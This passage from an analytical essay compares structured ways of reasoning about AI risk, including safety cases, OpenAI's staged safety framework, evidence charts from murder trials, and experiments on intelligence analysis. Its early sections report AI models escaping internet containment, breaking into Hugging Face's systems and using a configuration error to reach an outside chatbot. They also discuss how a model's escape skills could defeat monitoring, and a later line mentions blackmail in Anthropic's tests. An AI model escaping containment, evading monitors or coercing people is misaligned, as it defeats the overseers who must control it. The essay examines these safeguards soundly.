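Engineers are sceptical about such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom only one had a positive opinion of quantitative methods for judging confidence and 13 had a negative one. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say the totals mean little in absolute terms and are mainly useful for comparisons. In the example, reducing the doubt about monitoring from 0.4 to 0.1 would raise the product from 43% to 65%, while removing all doubt about revising the safety case would raise it only to 48%. The company should therefore work on monitoring first, unless that would be far more expensive, and this conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures.

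#### What OpenAI requires

Developers can no longer make an inability argument about cyberattacks for some of the newest models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. The company therefore has to argue that it can control such a model or trust it.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

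*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published that November, sets out a framework with three stages: research, use by employees and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI trains models without live internet access, monitors everything its frontier models do and must be able to stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Before employees can use a model outside the research environment, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Public release requires more safety tests, including tests by outside parties for the most capable models. If the evidence isn't good enough, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model, and it says it has already held back GPT-6.1 Astra for this reason.

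The framework relies on four layers of protection: training the model to behave well, restricting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. Serious harm should require all four to fail. If each had a 10% chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of all four failing would be 0.01%. If a single weakness could defeat them all, that chance could be as high as 10%. A very capable model might pose this problem, since the skills that help it escape from a restricted environment could also help it avoid detection.

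Two incidents in 2026 give some evidence about the layers. In July, OpenAI models got past the controls that were supposed to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, a research model used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), monitors noticed the September incident within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the work did not stop for another two and a half hours.

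So monitoring worked when containment failed, which is better than one would expect if the layers always failed together. The long delay was between noticing the problem and stopping the model, which is where the side-claim in the cyberattack example would have been false. OpenAI's 35-second limit covers only part of that delay, because it starts when somebody gives the order.

Barrett and colleagues want people outside the company to search the safety case itself for flaws. 日本時事新聞 lists OpenAI's outside tests under the public release stage, and says that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research later produced their own reports on the July incident. Both incidents occurred during research, before the release stage.

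## What charting the evidence showed in court cases

Safety cases for advanced AI are too new for anyone to know whether they improve decisions. Charts of trial evidence have a longer history, and researchers have drawn them for several real murder cases. These studies offer good evidence that charts show exactly where a case is weak, but almost none that charts lead people to a better verdict than they would reach by reading the file.

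### Sacco and Vanzetti

On 15 April 1920, robbers in South Braintree, Massachusetts, shot and killed two men carrying a shoe company's payroll. Police arrested Nicola Sacco and Bartolomeo Vanzetti, both anarchists. A jury convicted them of murder in 1921, and the state executed them in 1927. People still disagree about whether they were guilty.

The statistician Jay Kadane and David Schum, who had worked on revising Wigmore's method, published a book analysing the Sacco and Vanzetti case in 1996. Schum describes their method in *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence* (1999). They collected 395 items of evidence, 226 from the trial and 169 from later investigations. The prosecution had to prove that somebody killed the guard Alessandro Berardelli, that this happened during a robbery, and that Sacco shot him intentionally with Vanzetti's help. The defence disputed only the last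 claim. To support it, the prosecution relied on eyewitnesses, firearms evidence, and the two men's behaviour after their arrest, which it took as a sign of guilt.

Neither side at a trial has to spell out every step of its reasoning, so Kadane and Schum had to construct the arguments themselves. They charted the case from the prosecution's point of view, in 28 sectors. Only 164 of the 395 items in the chart bore directly on one of the three claims. The other 231 were *ancillary evidence*, meaning evidence about the strength of other evidence, such as whether a witness had a clear view.

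Ancillary evidence also helped them assign probabilities. There are no statistics on how often a particular witness to a particular robbery is right, and Schum argues that without ancillary evidence about the witness there would be no basis for a probability.

#### Two eyewitnesses

One sector covers what Sacco was doing at the time of the shooting. Lewis Pelser, who worked on the second floor of a factory overlooking the street, said he had heard shots and seen from a window a man he identified at the trial as Sacco. Lewis Wade, about 150 feet away, would say only that he saw a man who looked like Sacco. Four defence witnesses across the street said Sacco was not the gunman.

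Pelser's testimony supports the claim that Sacco was at the scene of the shooting, which in turn supports the claim that Sacco fired. The first step depends on whether Pelser could see the street. *Arguments in the Sacco and Vanzetti case*, a web page based on the work of Kadane and Schum and of Floris Bex and colleagues, sets out the dispute over this. A fellow worker named Constantino testified that Pelser was under a bench during the shooting, but became less sure under cross-examination. The objection that Pelser couldn't see doesn't depend on Constantino's testimony, though, because Pelser himself admitted having been under the bench. Pelser could still have looked out before or after taking cover, so the most useful missing fact is when he did so.

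Kadane and Schum also wrote a formula for the strength of each witness's testimony. For Pelser, it amounts to

likelihood ratio = h / (s × h + (1 − s) × f).

Here h is the chance that Pelser would identify Sacco if Sacco was there, f is the chance that he would identify him if Sacco was not there, and s is the chance that Sacco was there without being the gunman. If h is 0.8, f is 0.2 and s is 0.1, the ratio is 0.8/0.26, or about 3.1.

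Wade's testimony adds less once the jury has heard Pelser. If Sacco was at the scene, then a man who looked like Sacco was certainly there, so a jury that fully trusted Pelser would learn nothing from Wade. Suppose instead that Pelser is as unreliable as in the example, and that Wade would report a lookalike 90% of the time if one was there and 10% of the time if not. Suppose also that, if Sacco was not there, there is a 30% chance that someone else resembling him was. Wade's testimony alone then has a ratio of about 2.3, but after Pelser's it has a ratio of only 1.8. Multiplying the two witnesses' separate ratios ignores this dependence and gives 7.0, which overstates the case against Sacco. The correct figure for both witnesses is 5.4.

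#### The bullet marked III

The firearms evidence has more steps. Dr Magrath, who performed the autopsy, testified that he took four bullets from Berardelli's body, scratched a Roman numeral on each, and found that number III had caused the death. The prosecution showed the jury a .32-calibre bullet marked III and a .32 Colt pistol that it said police had taken from Sacco. Both sides fired test bullets through the pistol, and the prosecution claimed that the markings matched.

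For this to show that Sacco was the killer, the bullet in court must be the one from the body, and it must have come from the pistol in court. That pistol must be the one Sacco was carrying when he was arrested, and Sacco must have been the person who fired it during the robbery. For the last step, the prosecution relied partly on Pelser, who also said he saw Sacco fire a weapon, but who admitted hiding under a bench. The eyewitness evidence and the firearms evidence therefore both depend partly on him, though they look independent.

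Kadane and Schum used Bayesian network software for the parts of the case they found too complicated for handwritten formulas. In their network for the bullet, two claims are stronger together than separately. A match between the bullet and the pistol proves little if somebody else may have fired the pistol, and evidence that Sacco fired the pistol is more damaging if the fatal bullet came from it.

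Laying out the steps also explains why decades of ballistics tests, which continued until at least 1983, did not end the argument. A test can show whether the bullet in court came from the pistol in court, but not whether that bullet came from Berardelli's body. According to a critical article on the History News Network, the historian David Kaiser claimed that the prosecution had shown the jury a false bullet. If that is true, even a perfect match would not be evidence of who killed Berardelli. Only evidence about who handled the bullet between the autopsy and the trial could settle whether it was genuine.

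#### What the analysis did to the verdict

Schum and Kadane chose different sets of probabilities to represent different views of the witnesses, and calculated how strong the evidence would be on each view. Schum calls these calculations stories with different endings, and his account of the study gives no single probability of guilt for either man. He had found in earlier work that a large change to one input sometimes makes almost no difference, while a tiny change to another can change the result greatly. Two people who disagree can use calculations like these to find out which of their disagreements affect the result, but they can't use them to settle who is right about Pelser.

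People who studied the case without such a chart also reached different conclusions. The writer Francis Russell first claimed that both men were unjustly executed. Four years later, after going back over the record and arranging new ballistic tests, he argued for a split verdict in *Sacco Guilty, Vanzetti Innocent*. Kaiser, who wrote a book with William Young about the newer evidence, told The New York Review of Books that both men were almost certainly innocent. JURIST's *The Trial of Sacco and Vanzetti* reports that hardly anyone had considered a split verdict before a ballistics test in 1961. An analyst following the argument about the bullet could have thought of one much earlier, because that argument concerns only Sacco's pistol. But the disputed claim at the top of Kadane and Schum's chart names both men, so the analyst would have to divide it to allow for a split verdict.

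None of this shows whether charting a case leads to better judgement than reading about it. To test that, researchers would have to give similar people the same case file, only some of them with the chart, and know who committed the crime.

#### Later versions of the chart

A chart of 395 items is hard to read. *Object-oriented graphical representations of complex patterns of evidence* (Hepler, Dawid and Leucari, 2007) used the same case to show how putting small networks inside larger ones can help. A reader can look at the overall argument first and open the part about a witness's credibility only when it matters. Analysts can also reuse that part for other witnesses, which saves work, but any mistake in it would then be repeated for every witness.

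The version based on Bex and colleagues' work leaves out probabilities and focuses on which claim each objection attacks. Albert Frantello, a defence witness, saw two men leaning against a fence five minutes before the robbery and said that Sacco was not one of them. The prosecution asked him to describe some of the jurors, and he got their characteristics wrong, which is a good reason to doubt his eyesight or attention. But Frantello also said that one of the men at the fence spoke "American", whereas Sacco spoke broken English. His mistakes about the jurors give much less reason to doubt what he heard.

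### The Simonshaven case

In 2011, a woman died violently while walking with her husband in a recreation area near the Dutch village of Simonshaven. Prakken, Bex and Mackor, in *Editors' Review and Introduction*, give the couple the pseudonyms Jenny and Ed Lourens. They had marital problems and were living apart. Ed said that a man had jumped out of the bushes and knocked him unconscious, and that he woke to find Jenny dead beside him. A court convicted him of manslaughter.

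It then emerged that another man had killed three women in the same area. He had a map with crosses near the murder scenes, and some of the marked places had pits. An accomplice said the killer hid in them. Investigators found nothing to connect this man with Jenny's death, and the appeal court convicted Ed again.

Researchers who favoured different methods wrote six analyses of the case. They worked from translations of the two rulings and of the arguments on appeal, without the full case file. They aimed to compare the methods, not to find out who killed Jenny.

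#### The Bayesian network

Fenton, Neil and colleagues built the network in *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case using Bayesian Networks* (2018) in about 25 hours of combined work by four people. They chose the probabilities mostly by judgement, then added the evidence in stages.

| Evidence added | Probability that Ed is guilty |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| He had a motive and was physically capable of the attack. | 21% |
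| Associates said he had owned that type of gun, and a witness saw a car at a pump station where he could have discarded it. | 53% |
| Forensic evidence linked his gun to the killing. | 93% |
| A witness contradicted his account of what the couple were doing. | 96% |
| Police handled the scene badly, so another attacker could have escaped. | 80% |
| Several facts pointed to the other killer, and Ed blamed a man in the bushes. | 46% |
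| Ed's description of that man did not fit the other killer. | 74% |

The final probability of guilt, 74%, is well short of the 95% that Fenton and colleagues treat as a possible threshold for conviction. If the forensic evidence is not credible, it falls to about 18%. But the biggest single change in the table comes from motive and physical capability, which multiply the odds of guilt by about 26.

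The result also depends on how many people were in the woods, because the network starts by giving Ed the same probability of being the killer as anyone else there. If there were only ten people, the final probability rises from 74% to just over 95%. That difference could decide between acquittal and conviction, and nobody had measured how many people were there.

Fenton and colleagues call the network reasonably robust because only seven of its 99 probabilities could, if changed alone, push the result above 95%. But this test offers limited reassurance, because it covers only changes that would make Ed appear guiltier, and it changes one probability at a time, although several could be wrong together. It also can't detect mistakes in the network's structure, such as treating a witness's honesty and accuracy as the same thing. During the appeal, a visit to the scene showed that a witness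 who claimed to have seen the couple in their car could hardly have seen people there, so that witness could have been honest but mistaken.

#### The arguments

Prakken (2020), in *An Argumentation-Based Analysis of the Simonshaven Case*, used a method descended from Wigmore's charts and assigned no probabilities. He started with the appeal court's reasons and rebuilt the ones he found unconvincing. In his version, the argument for guilt is that Ed had the opportunity, the means and a motive, that his guilt would explain several observations, and that no one else is a plausible attacker. The main counterargument is that the other killer is a plausible attacker.

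A set of rules then determines the status of each argument. An argument is *justified* if it survives every attack, and *overruled* if a justified argument defeats it. If a conflict can't be resolved, the arguments on both sides are *defensible*. The argument for Ed's guilt was defensible, which is not enough for a conviction.

Prakken traced this result to three questions: how strong the case is that the other killer was the attacker, whether the police searched properly for traces of another attacker, and whether Ed's behaviour after the crime could be explained if he was telling the truth. Someone who answered these questions in the prosecution's favour could convict him without contradicting themselves.

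#### Where the methods agreed and parted

Neither the network nor the argument chart supported a conviction, and the other killer and the quality of the police work were central to both. The result of Fenton and colleagues' network depends heavily on forensic evidence about the gun, whereas in Prakken's chart the objection that nobody had found a gun at the scene fails because Ed had time to get rid of it. The number of people in the woods can decide the case in the network, but Prakken's chart doesn't use it.

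Prakken's analysis and the network also treat witnesses differently. Prakken accepts what a witness says unless there is a specific reason to doubt it, as judges often do, though he questions whether witnesses in criminal cases are reliable enough for this. The network includes from the start the possibility that any witness is wrong.

Prakken found one possible mistake by the appeal court, which concluded that Ed had lied because four witnesses contradicted him. The evidence about the other killer made Ed's story more believable, and the court may not have considered that when judging his honesty. A network makes this adjustment automatically. In Fenton and colleagues' model, the evidence pointing to the other killer raised Ed's credibility from 2% to 6%, so the mistake may not have mattered much. Fenton and colleagues did not check the judges' reasoning for errors.

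Both analyses left out the possibility that a criminal might have attacked Ed because of Ed's own involvement in crime, which Christian Dahlman considered in a separate Bayesian analysis. Prakken thought this too implausible to include. Fenton and colleagues assumed that the killer was either Ed or the man in the bushes, because the defence had suggested nobody else. If the omission was a mistake, neither Prakken nor Fenton and colleagues could have discovered it from their diagrams.

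*A Scenario Approach to the Simonshaven Case* (van Koppen and Mackor, 2020) instead compares whole stories about what happened. *The Hybrid Theory of Stories and Arguments Applied to the Simonshaven Case* (Bex, 2020) combines stories with arguments. Verheij (2019) used a formal model that can represent arguments, stories and probabilities together. A story makes it easier to keep the whole case in mind, which Prakken admits is hard with a chart like his.

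The critics also disagreed about which analysis was best. Di Bello (2019), in *Plausibility and Reasonable Doubt in the Simonshaven Case*, argues that neither Prakken nor van Koppen and Mackor explain clearly what makes an account plausible, and so they cannot explain when doubt is reasonable. Meester (2019), in *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court*, argues that a Bayesian analysis of a whole case is not feasible and that assigning actual numbers raises serious problems. The network's sensitivity to the number of people in the woods supports Meester's second point, although the network had some value in making that problem visible.

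Prakken suspects that different people using the same method would draw different diagrams, since analysts can disagree about which evidence is relevant and which generalisations to accept. The four members of Fenton's team first drafted their networks separately, and the drafts were fairly similar apart from their level of detail. But all four used the same standard building blocks, so this is limited evidence that other analysts would agree.

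Two courts read the evidence in the ordinary way and convicted Ed, but two structured analyses did not support conviction. The courts may still have been right, because the judges had access to evidence the researchers never saw, and Fenton and colleagues, to save time, left out some of what they did see.

### Three diagrams of the Kercher evidence

*A comparison of graphical methods* (Dawid, Dotto and colleagues, 2024) compares Wigmore charts and Bayesian networks with *chain event graphs*, which show the different ways events could have unfolded. It uses the first Italian trial of Raffaele Sollecito and Amanda Knox for the murder of Meredith Kercher, which ended in their conviction. Italy's highest court later acquitted both.

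Three teams each used a different method to represent the evidence about a knife. BioSS's *Silent Witnesses*, a summary of the project, reports that each method had advantages and disadvantages, and that together they gave a better overview. Dawid and colleagues concluded that the methods suit three different audiences. They deliberately gave no opinion on the merits of the case, so the study can't show whether any of the diagrams would have led a court to the right verdict.

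### Arguments about Bayesian networks

Sometimes the dispute is about the network itself. In two Dutch criminal cases, an expert for the prosecution presented a Bayesian analysis of the whole case, and the courts appointed Prakken to comment on it. Prakken (2020) later examined the structure of these exchanges in *A new use case for argumentation support tools*.

Prakken sorted the arguments by *argument scheme*, a common pattern of reasoning that comes with standard questions for testing it. For example, one question for testing "an expert says this, so it is presumably true" is whether the expert is biased. Several known schemes fitted the exchanges, and he added a new one for arguments from statistics. Sorting arguments this way can separate an objection to a number from an objection to the expertise behind it. But Prakken took part in both disputes, so his analysis is not a neutral test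 of whether the sorting helps judges.

*Supporting Discussions About Forensic Bayesian Networks Using Argumentation* (Wieten, Bex and colleagues, 2019) gives a more detailed example, a disagreement at the Netherlands Forensic Institute about a Bayesian network. The network estimates which fingers left two marks at a crime scene, so that police can search a fingerprint database faster. Its designers, Doekhie and colleagues, included a node for the hand that left the marks, because a database showed that one hand leaves marks more often than the other.

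Another expert, Doshi, wanted to remove the node. Doshi did not dispute the data, but pointed out that anyone who knows which finger left a mark also knows which hand did. The nodes for the fingers therefore already contained the information about hands, and removing the extra node would simplify the network. Setting out the arguments this way shows that more data about hands would not resolve the disagreement.

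Wieten and colleagues had a list of standard questions about arguments from data, such as whether the data are relevant and representative. Doshi's objection did not fit any of them, so they had to adapt one. A checklist can help people find objections, but this one would have missed Doshi's, which was the one that mattered. Their method also resolves a conflict only as far as the experts can say which arguments they consider stronger.

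### From a past crime to a future catastrophe

Most of the researchers in these studies were testing methods they already believed in. Prakken and colleagues say this of every analysis in the Simonshaven project except Prakken's own. All of the studies of whole crimes looked back at cases that courts had already decided, and none had an independent way to learn the truth. Practical use has also been slow. Fenton and colleagues recall that one enthusiast predicted in 1991 that trial lawyers would routinely use Bayesian networks within two or three years. *Events and identity in probabilistic models of legal evidence* suggests that this is partly because experts may be able to model individual items of evidence but lack the authority to model a whole case. Judges and jurors have the authority to weigh all the evidence, but they usually lack the technical skill.

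People kept testing whether the bullet marked III matched the pistol, but the dispute over where the bullet had come from needed a different kind of evidence. Likewise, more laboratory tests of AI models would do little to support the step from today's models to later systems in real use. Charting the argument makes it easier to notice when new evidence keeps strengthening a step that wasn't the weakest one.

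The Sacco and Vanzetti study also suggests that charts of AI risk need far more ancillary evidence, which is evidence about the reliability of other evidence. More than half of Kadane and Schum's items were of this kind. A comparable chart for AI would record how researchers selected each test, what choices they left open to the model, whether other groups reproduced the result and who paid for the work.

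Other advantages of a trial do not carry over to arguments about AI risk. Criminal law specifies what the prosecution has to prove, and Schum knows of no other field with such a rule. Carlsmith had to choose his own six premises, and another analyst could reasonably choose different ones. In Simonshaven, the number of people in the woods gave the network at least a shaky starting point, but nobody can count possible futures in the same way.

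The conclusion of a murder chart is also already true or false, because it concerns a past event. Even perfect evidence about present AI systems would not settle what companies and governments will do later.

Claims about the future are easier to test in one respect, because some early premises of an argument about AI will turn out true or false within a few years. If its author publishes the chart and the credences now, other people can later check whether the steps that looked weak were the ones that failed. Nobody can check Kadane and Schum's calculations against the truth, since nobody is likely to discover for certain who shot Berardelli.

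## What experiments on structured intelligence analysis found

The studies of murder cases could not show whether charts improve judgement, because nobody knew the right answers or compared people who used a chart with people who didn't. To avoid these problems, psychologists who study intelligence analysis usually invent a case, work out the correct answer, and ask some people to use a structured method while others work as they like.

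Much of this research concerns *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (ACH), which Richards Heuer of the US Central Intelligence Agency devised to counter *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for or rely on evidence that supports a favoured idea. Structured techniques were optional for American intelligence agencies until a 2004 law required their use, following the attacks of September 2001 and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Part of the case for the invasion rested on claims about Iraqi biological weapons that an informant code-named Curveball had made up. A US government handbook says ACH "has proved to be a highly effective technique" for large amounts of data, but *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) points out that the handbook cites no evidence for this.

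### How ACH works

An analyst using ACH lists the possible hypotheses and the significant evidence, then draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. Working one row at a time, the analyst rates how consistent the item is with each hypothesis, and later removes items that don't help distinguish between the hypotheses. The analyst then adds up the evidence against each hypothesis and prefers the one with the least. Finally, the analyst checks whether a different reading of a few critical items would change the result, reports the conclusions, and lists future events to watch for.

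*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) gives an example in which police want to know whether a graffiti suspect is a gang member or a street artist.

| Evidence | Gang member | Street artist |
|---|---|---|
| A background check suggests the suspect is "likely" a street artist. | −2 | 0 |
| An informant of unknown reliability says the suspect is a street artist. | −0.5 | 0 |
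| A completely reliable informant says the suspect is a gang member. | 0 | −4 |
| Total | −2.5 | −4 |

An item of evidence that is inconsistent with a hypothesis gets a negative score, which is more negative if the analyst considers the item reliable and relevant. Consistent items score zero. Less evidence counts against the gang hypothesis, so the analyst should prefer it.

A calculation with probabilities agrees in this case. Suppose "likely" means 75%, the first informant is right 55% of the time and the second 95%. The odds that the suspect is a gang member are then

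(0.25/0.75) × (0.45/0.55) × (0.95/0.05) = 5.2,

or a probability of about 84%. ACH gives only the ranking.

The two methods can also disagree, because ACH ignores evidence in a hypothesis's favour. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, four items are highly consistent with hypothesis A and one is highly inconsistent with it. For hypothesis B, three items are neutral, one is consistent and one is inconsistent. B ranks higher under ACH, with a score of −1 against −2 for A. But suppose the five ratings, from highly consistent to highly inconsistent, mean that an item has a probability of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0.1 if the hypothesis is true. If the items are independent, the evidence as a whole is 2.5 times as probable under A as under B.

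Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a universal claim but never prove it. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but a single report rarely refutes a claim about a particular case, such as whether a country is building a nuclear weapon.

The scores also depend on how harshly an analyst marks. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count mildly against A and three items count more strongly against B. Each analyst gives A a total of −5. An analyst who readily uses the harshest rating gives B −6 and prefers A, one who uses it sparingly gives B −3 and prefers B, and one in between may score them equally.

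ACH has no step to account for items of evidence that depend on each other. In the graffiti case, suppose that a second police file copies the background check. An analyst who gives the copy its own row adds another −2 to the gang column, and the preferred answer switches to street artist even though the copy contains no new information. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) reports that ACH users tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap easier to see. An analyst could make the same mistake with several laboratory tests of AI models that all rest on one assumption.

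### Trials with analysts and with the public

Mandel and colleagues randomly divided 50 British intelligence analysts into two groups. One group had just taken a course in ACH and had to use it. The other took the course after the experiment and could use any approach.

The analysts had to work out which of four tribes a detainee belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the region's population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe. For example, the detainee was under 40, as were 90% of the people in the two larger tribes and 10% of those in the two smaller ones. If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, the correct probabilities for the four tribes, in the same order, are 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

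The ACH group's answers were wrong by 26 percentage points on average, and the other group's by 21. Random answers would have been wrong by 33. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, so the trial doesn't show that ACH makes analysts less accurate. But it makes a large benefit unlikely, since the 95% confidence interval for ACH's effect runs from a 2-point reduction in error to an 11-point increase. The ACH group was no better at ranking the tribes either.

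Both groups gave incoherent probabilities for the four tribes, which should have added up to 100% but added up to 177% with ACH and 154% without it. That difference could also be due to chance. Probabilities that added up to the wrong total accounted for 73% of the ACH group's error and 50% of the other group's, a statistically significant difference. When the analysts judged only whether the detainee came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, both groups' totals were close to 100%. Tversky and Koehler had found that splitting a claim into parts had the same effect on students.

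ACH did make analysts much better at one task, judging which characteristics were most useful for identifying the tribe. The correlation between their ratings and the correct values was 0.68, compared with 0.17 in the other group. But within the ACH group, analysts whose ratings were more accurate did not give noticeably more accurate probabilities. Mandel and colleagues speculate that going through the table row by row makes analysts pay attention to each characteristic, but that they then combine the characteristics by crudely adding them up.

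The analysts' written work gives some idea of why the groups performed so similarly. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, found that the analysts trained in ACH did not follow all its steps. Most of them also counted evidence in favour of a hypothesis, which ACH does not allow. Of the analysts who were free to choose their approach, 80% drew a table much like ACH's. The trial therefore compared ACH with analysts' own tables more than with intuition. Dhami and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether ACH reduced confirmation bias.

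Karvetski and Mandel used six graffiti cases like the one above, with the evidence given in phrases such as "likely" and "fairly reliable". This addressed a possible objection from defenders of ACH, that real intelligence rarely comes with exact percentages. Their 227 participants were Canadian graduates, not analysts. Before seeing the cases, each participant put a number on every phrase, and the researchers used those numbers to calculate what the participant should conclude.

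ACH again made no clear difference. In both groups, participants' answers were about 31 percentage points away from what their own numbers implied, and their probabilities for the two hypotheses added up to more than 100%. ACH users were slightly less consistent when they judged two cases with the same structure, though this difference was of borderline statistical significance. Evidence they considered no better than a coin toss still affected their ACH scores about 30% as much as evidence they considered certain.

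Both groups were also too cautious. The participants' own numbers implied answers averaging 33 points away from 50%, but the answers they gave, after a correction for their wrong totals, averaged only 13 points away. This is some indirect experimental support for the complaint that people who estimate a chain of premises update too little. It is indirect because these participants were updating on evidence in front of them, not on imagined events. Some participants may also have interpreted the phrases differently when they read them in a case.

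In 2024, psychologists published two experiments on narrower questions. The first tested the layout of the table with 161 students and staff at a British university, who chose between two hypotheses using 12 items of evidence. Counting only supporting evidence would lead people to the first hypothesis, while taking contrary evidence into account would lead them to the second. Most of those who saw the standard ACH table, or a written description, chose the first hypothesis, which suggests confirmation bias. Most of those who saw a table with the hypotheses in rows and the evidence in columns did not, perhaps because it is easier to read across all the evidence for one hypothesis before moving on to the next.

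The second experiment tested whether analysts have the bias that ACH is meant to correct. Of 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets, 66% weighed evidence on both sides, 19% relied only on supporting evidence and 15% only on contrary evidence. Nearly all those who weighed both sides changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed, but only three of the nine who relied on contrary evidence, as ACH recommends, did. Nine people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result gives no reason to follow ACH's recommendation.

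Gustafson's *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* emphasises that a structured assessment leaves a record that other people can review and revise. None of these experiments tested that benefit. A table that doesn't help its author could still help a reviewer find a mistake, and allowing such review is also one of the main reasons for writing out an argument about AI risk.

### Correcting and averaging the answers

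Mandel and colleagues got much larger improvements by adjusting the analysts' answers afterwards. Their first correction made each analyst's four probabilities add up to 100% while changing them as little as possible. For example, if an analyst gave 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which add up to 120%, the correction subtracted 5 points from each. The correction reduced the average error by 35%, from 23 points to 15. Dividing each probability by the total did slightly better, with an average error of 13 points.

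Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 9 points, 61% below the original figure. Averaging the answers of just two or three analysts provided most of the benefit. Giving more weight to analysts whose original answers were more coherent did not help.

These percentages make the analysts look better than they were. Giving each tribe 25% would have produced an error of about 13 points. Ignoring all 12 characteristics and repeating the tribes' shares of the population would have produced an error of about 10. So correcting and averaging the work of 50 analysts gave probabilities about as accurate as the population figures they were given at the start.

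Averaging reduced the error of random answers by a similar amount, because it pulls extreme numbers towards the middle. But averaging the analysts' answers also improved their ranking of the tribes, which did not happen with random answers. The analysts therefore had some real information that was hard to see in any one person's answer.

The first correction would be easy to apply to AI risk. Someone could give a probability that Carlsmith's argument fails at the first premise, another that it fails at the second, and so on, and a last one that all six premises hold. Exactly one of these seven outcomes must occur, so their probabilities must add up to 100%. If they add up to 150%, anyone can see the mistake without knowing the true risk. But correcting the total would not show which of the seven numbers was wrong, and averaging would not remove a mistake that everyone shared.

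Training can also make people more coherent. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, gave 43 analysts a set of probability problems, briefly taught them how to organise the information, and then gave them a similar set. Before the lesson, 53% consistently chose the hypothesis they had just rated more probable. Afterwards, 83% did. This suggests that structure can help if it follows the rules of probability, though the improvement may not have lasted, since the second set came straight after the lesson.

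### Groups that build Bayesian networks

A larger project tried to use software to apply those rules. IARPA, the research body of the US intelligence agencies, paid four academic teams to develop tools for group reasoning through a programme called CREATE. One team built BARD, which small groups with no previous training use to construct a Bayesian network together.

*BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) describes a process with six steps. Users study the problem, choose the variables, draw arrows between them, enter the probabilities, try out the network on different scenarios and write a report. At each step, they work alone before they can see each other's work, then discuss the results anonymously and revise their own. This follows the *Delphi method*, which is meant to stop a group from deferring to its most forceful member.

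A training example concerns Sam, a swimmer who takes a drug test. About 1% of swimmers cheat. The test is positive for 95% of cheats and 2% of everyone else. One positive sample raises the probability that Sam cheated to 32%, and a second raises it to 96%. Then Sam's doctor confirms that Sam was taking a permitted medicine that can trigger a positive result, and the probability drops to 49%. People often fail to make this last adjustment, but a network makes it automatically if somebody has included the medicine.

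#### The main experiment

*Individuals vs. BARD* (2020) reports the main test of the system, which began with 256 people. Of these, 198 worked in 25 teams with BARD, while the other 58 worked alone with Google's office software and had some training in calculating probabilities by hand. Over five weeks they wrote reports on three problems, and markers gave points for correct answers and for specific observations that a good explanation should include.

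The first problem, about smoking and cancer, was fairly simple. The second, called Kernel Error, tested *explaining away*, which happens when evidence for one cause makes another less likely. For example, a wet lawn makes both rain and a sprinkler more likely, but learning that it rained makes the sprinkler less likely again. Similarly, evidence for one of the two explanations for the blackmail in Anthropic's tests makes the other less likely.

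The third problem, Cyberattack, was about dependent evidence, such as two medical tests of the same type that tend to fail together. People find it hard to judge how much the second result adds, even when they have exact figures.

The BARD teams outscored the individuals on all three problems, by 1.6, 2.2 and 1.4 standard deviations of the individuals' scores. If those scores follow a bell curve, the average team beat about 92% of individuals on the third problem and about 99% on the second. The teams still earned only 41% of the available points, and the individuals 17%, partly because people often left out observations the markers were looking for.

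The result for dependent evidence is less clear than the 1.4 suggests. The researchers added the dependence in the second half of the Cyberattack problem and expected BARD's advantage to grow then, but it did not. BARD may therefore improve probabilistic reasoning in general, without helping especially with dependent evidence. On Kernel Error, the advantage did grow slightly.

About half the participants in each condition dropped out before the end. The researchers had also designed the software and written two of the problems. They took sensible precautions, such as registering their plan in advance and disguising some reports to check whether markers favoured BARD's format, and found no sign of such a bias. An independent test would still have been more convincing. IARPA's testing team had planned one for all four CREATE systems, but it relied on volunteers who received no significant payment.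 So many dropped out, whichever system they were using, that IARPA ended the test early without statistically useful data. The BARD team had expected this and paid its participants.

#### What the tool and the teamwork each added

The main experiment can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of teamwork, because everyone without BARD worked alone. The same researchers had studied the two separately in two earlier experiments.

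| What the experiment tested | Comparison | Improvement in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Building networks alone | Individuals with BARD's network tools and individuals with Microsoft Word | 0.8 |
| Learning from other people's networks | Individuals' choices of variables and arrows before and after feedback | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| The whole system | Teams with BARD and individuals with Google's software | 1.4 to 2.2 |

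*Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* (2020) reports the experiment on building networks alone. That experiment also used the Kernel Error and Cyberattack problems, and it is the better evidence that drawing a network helps, because both groups worked alone. In the feedback experiment, participants saw networks that supposedly came from their teammates, but the researchers had selected them beforehand from the work of similar people. The feedback experiment shows that seeing other attempts can improve a network, but its participants never had to work with a real group.

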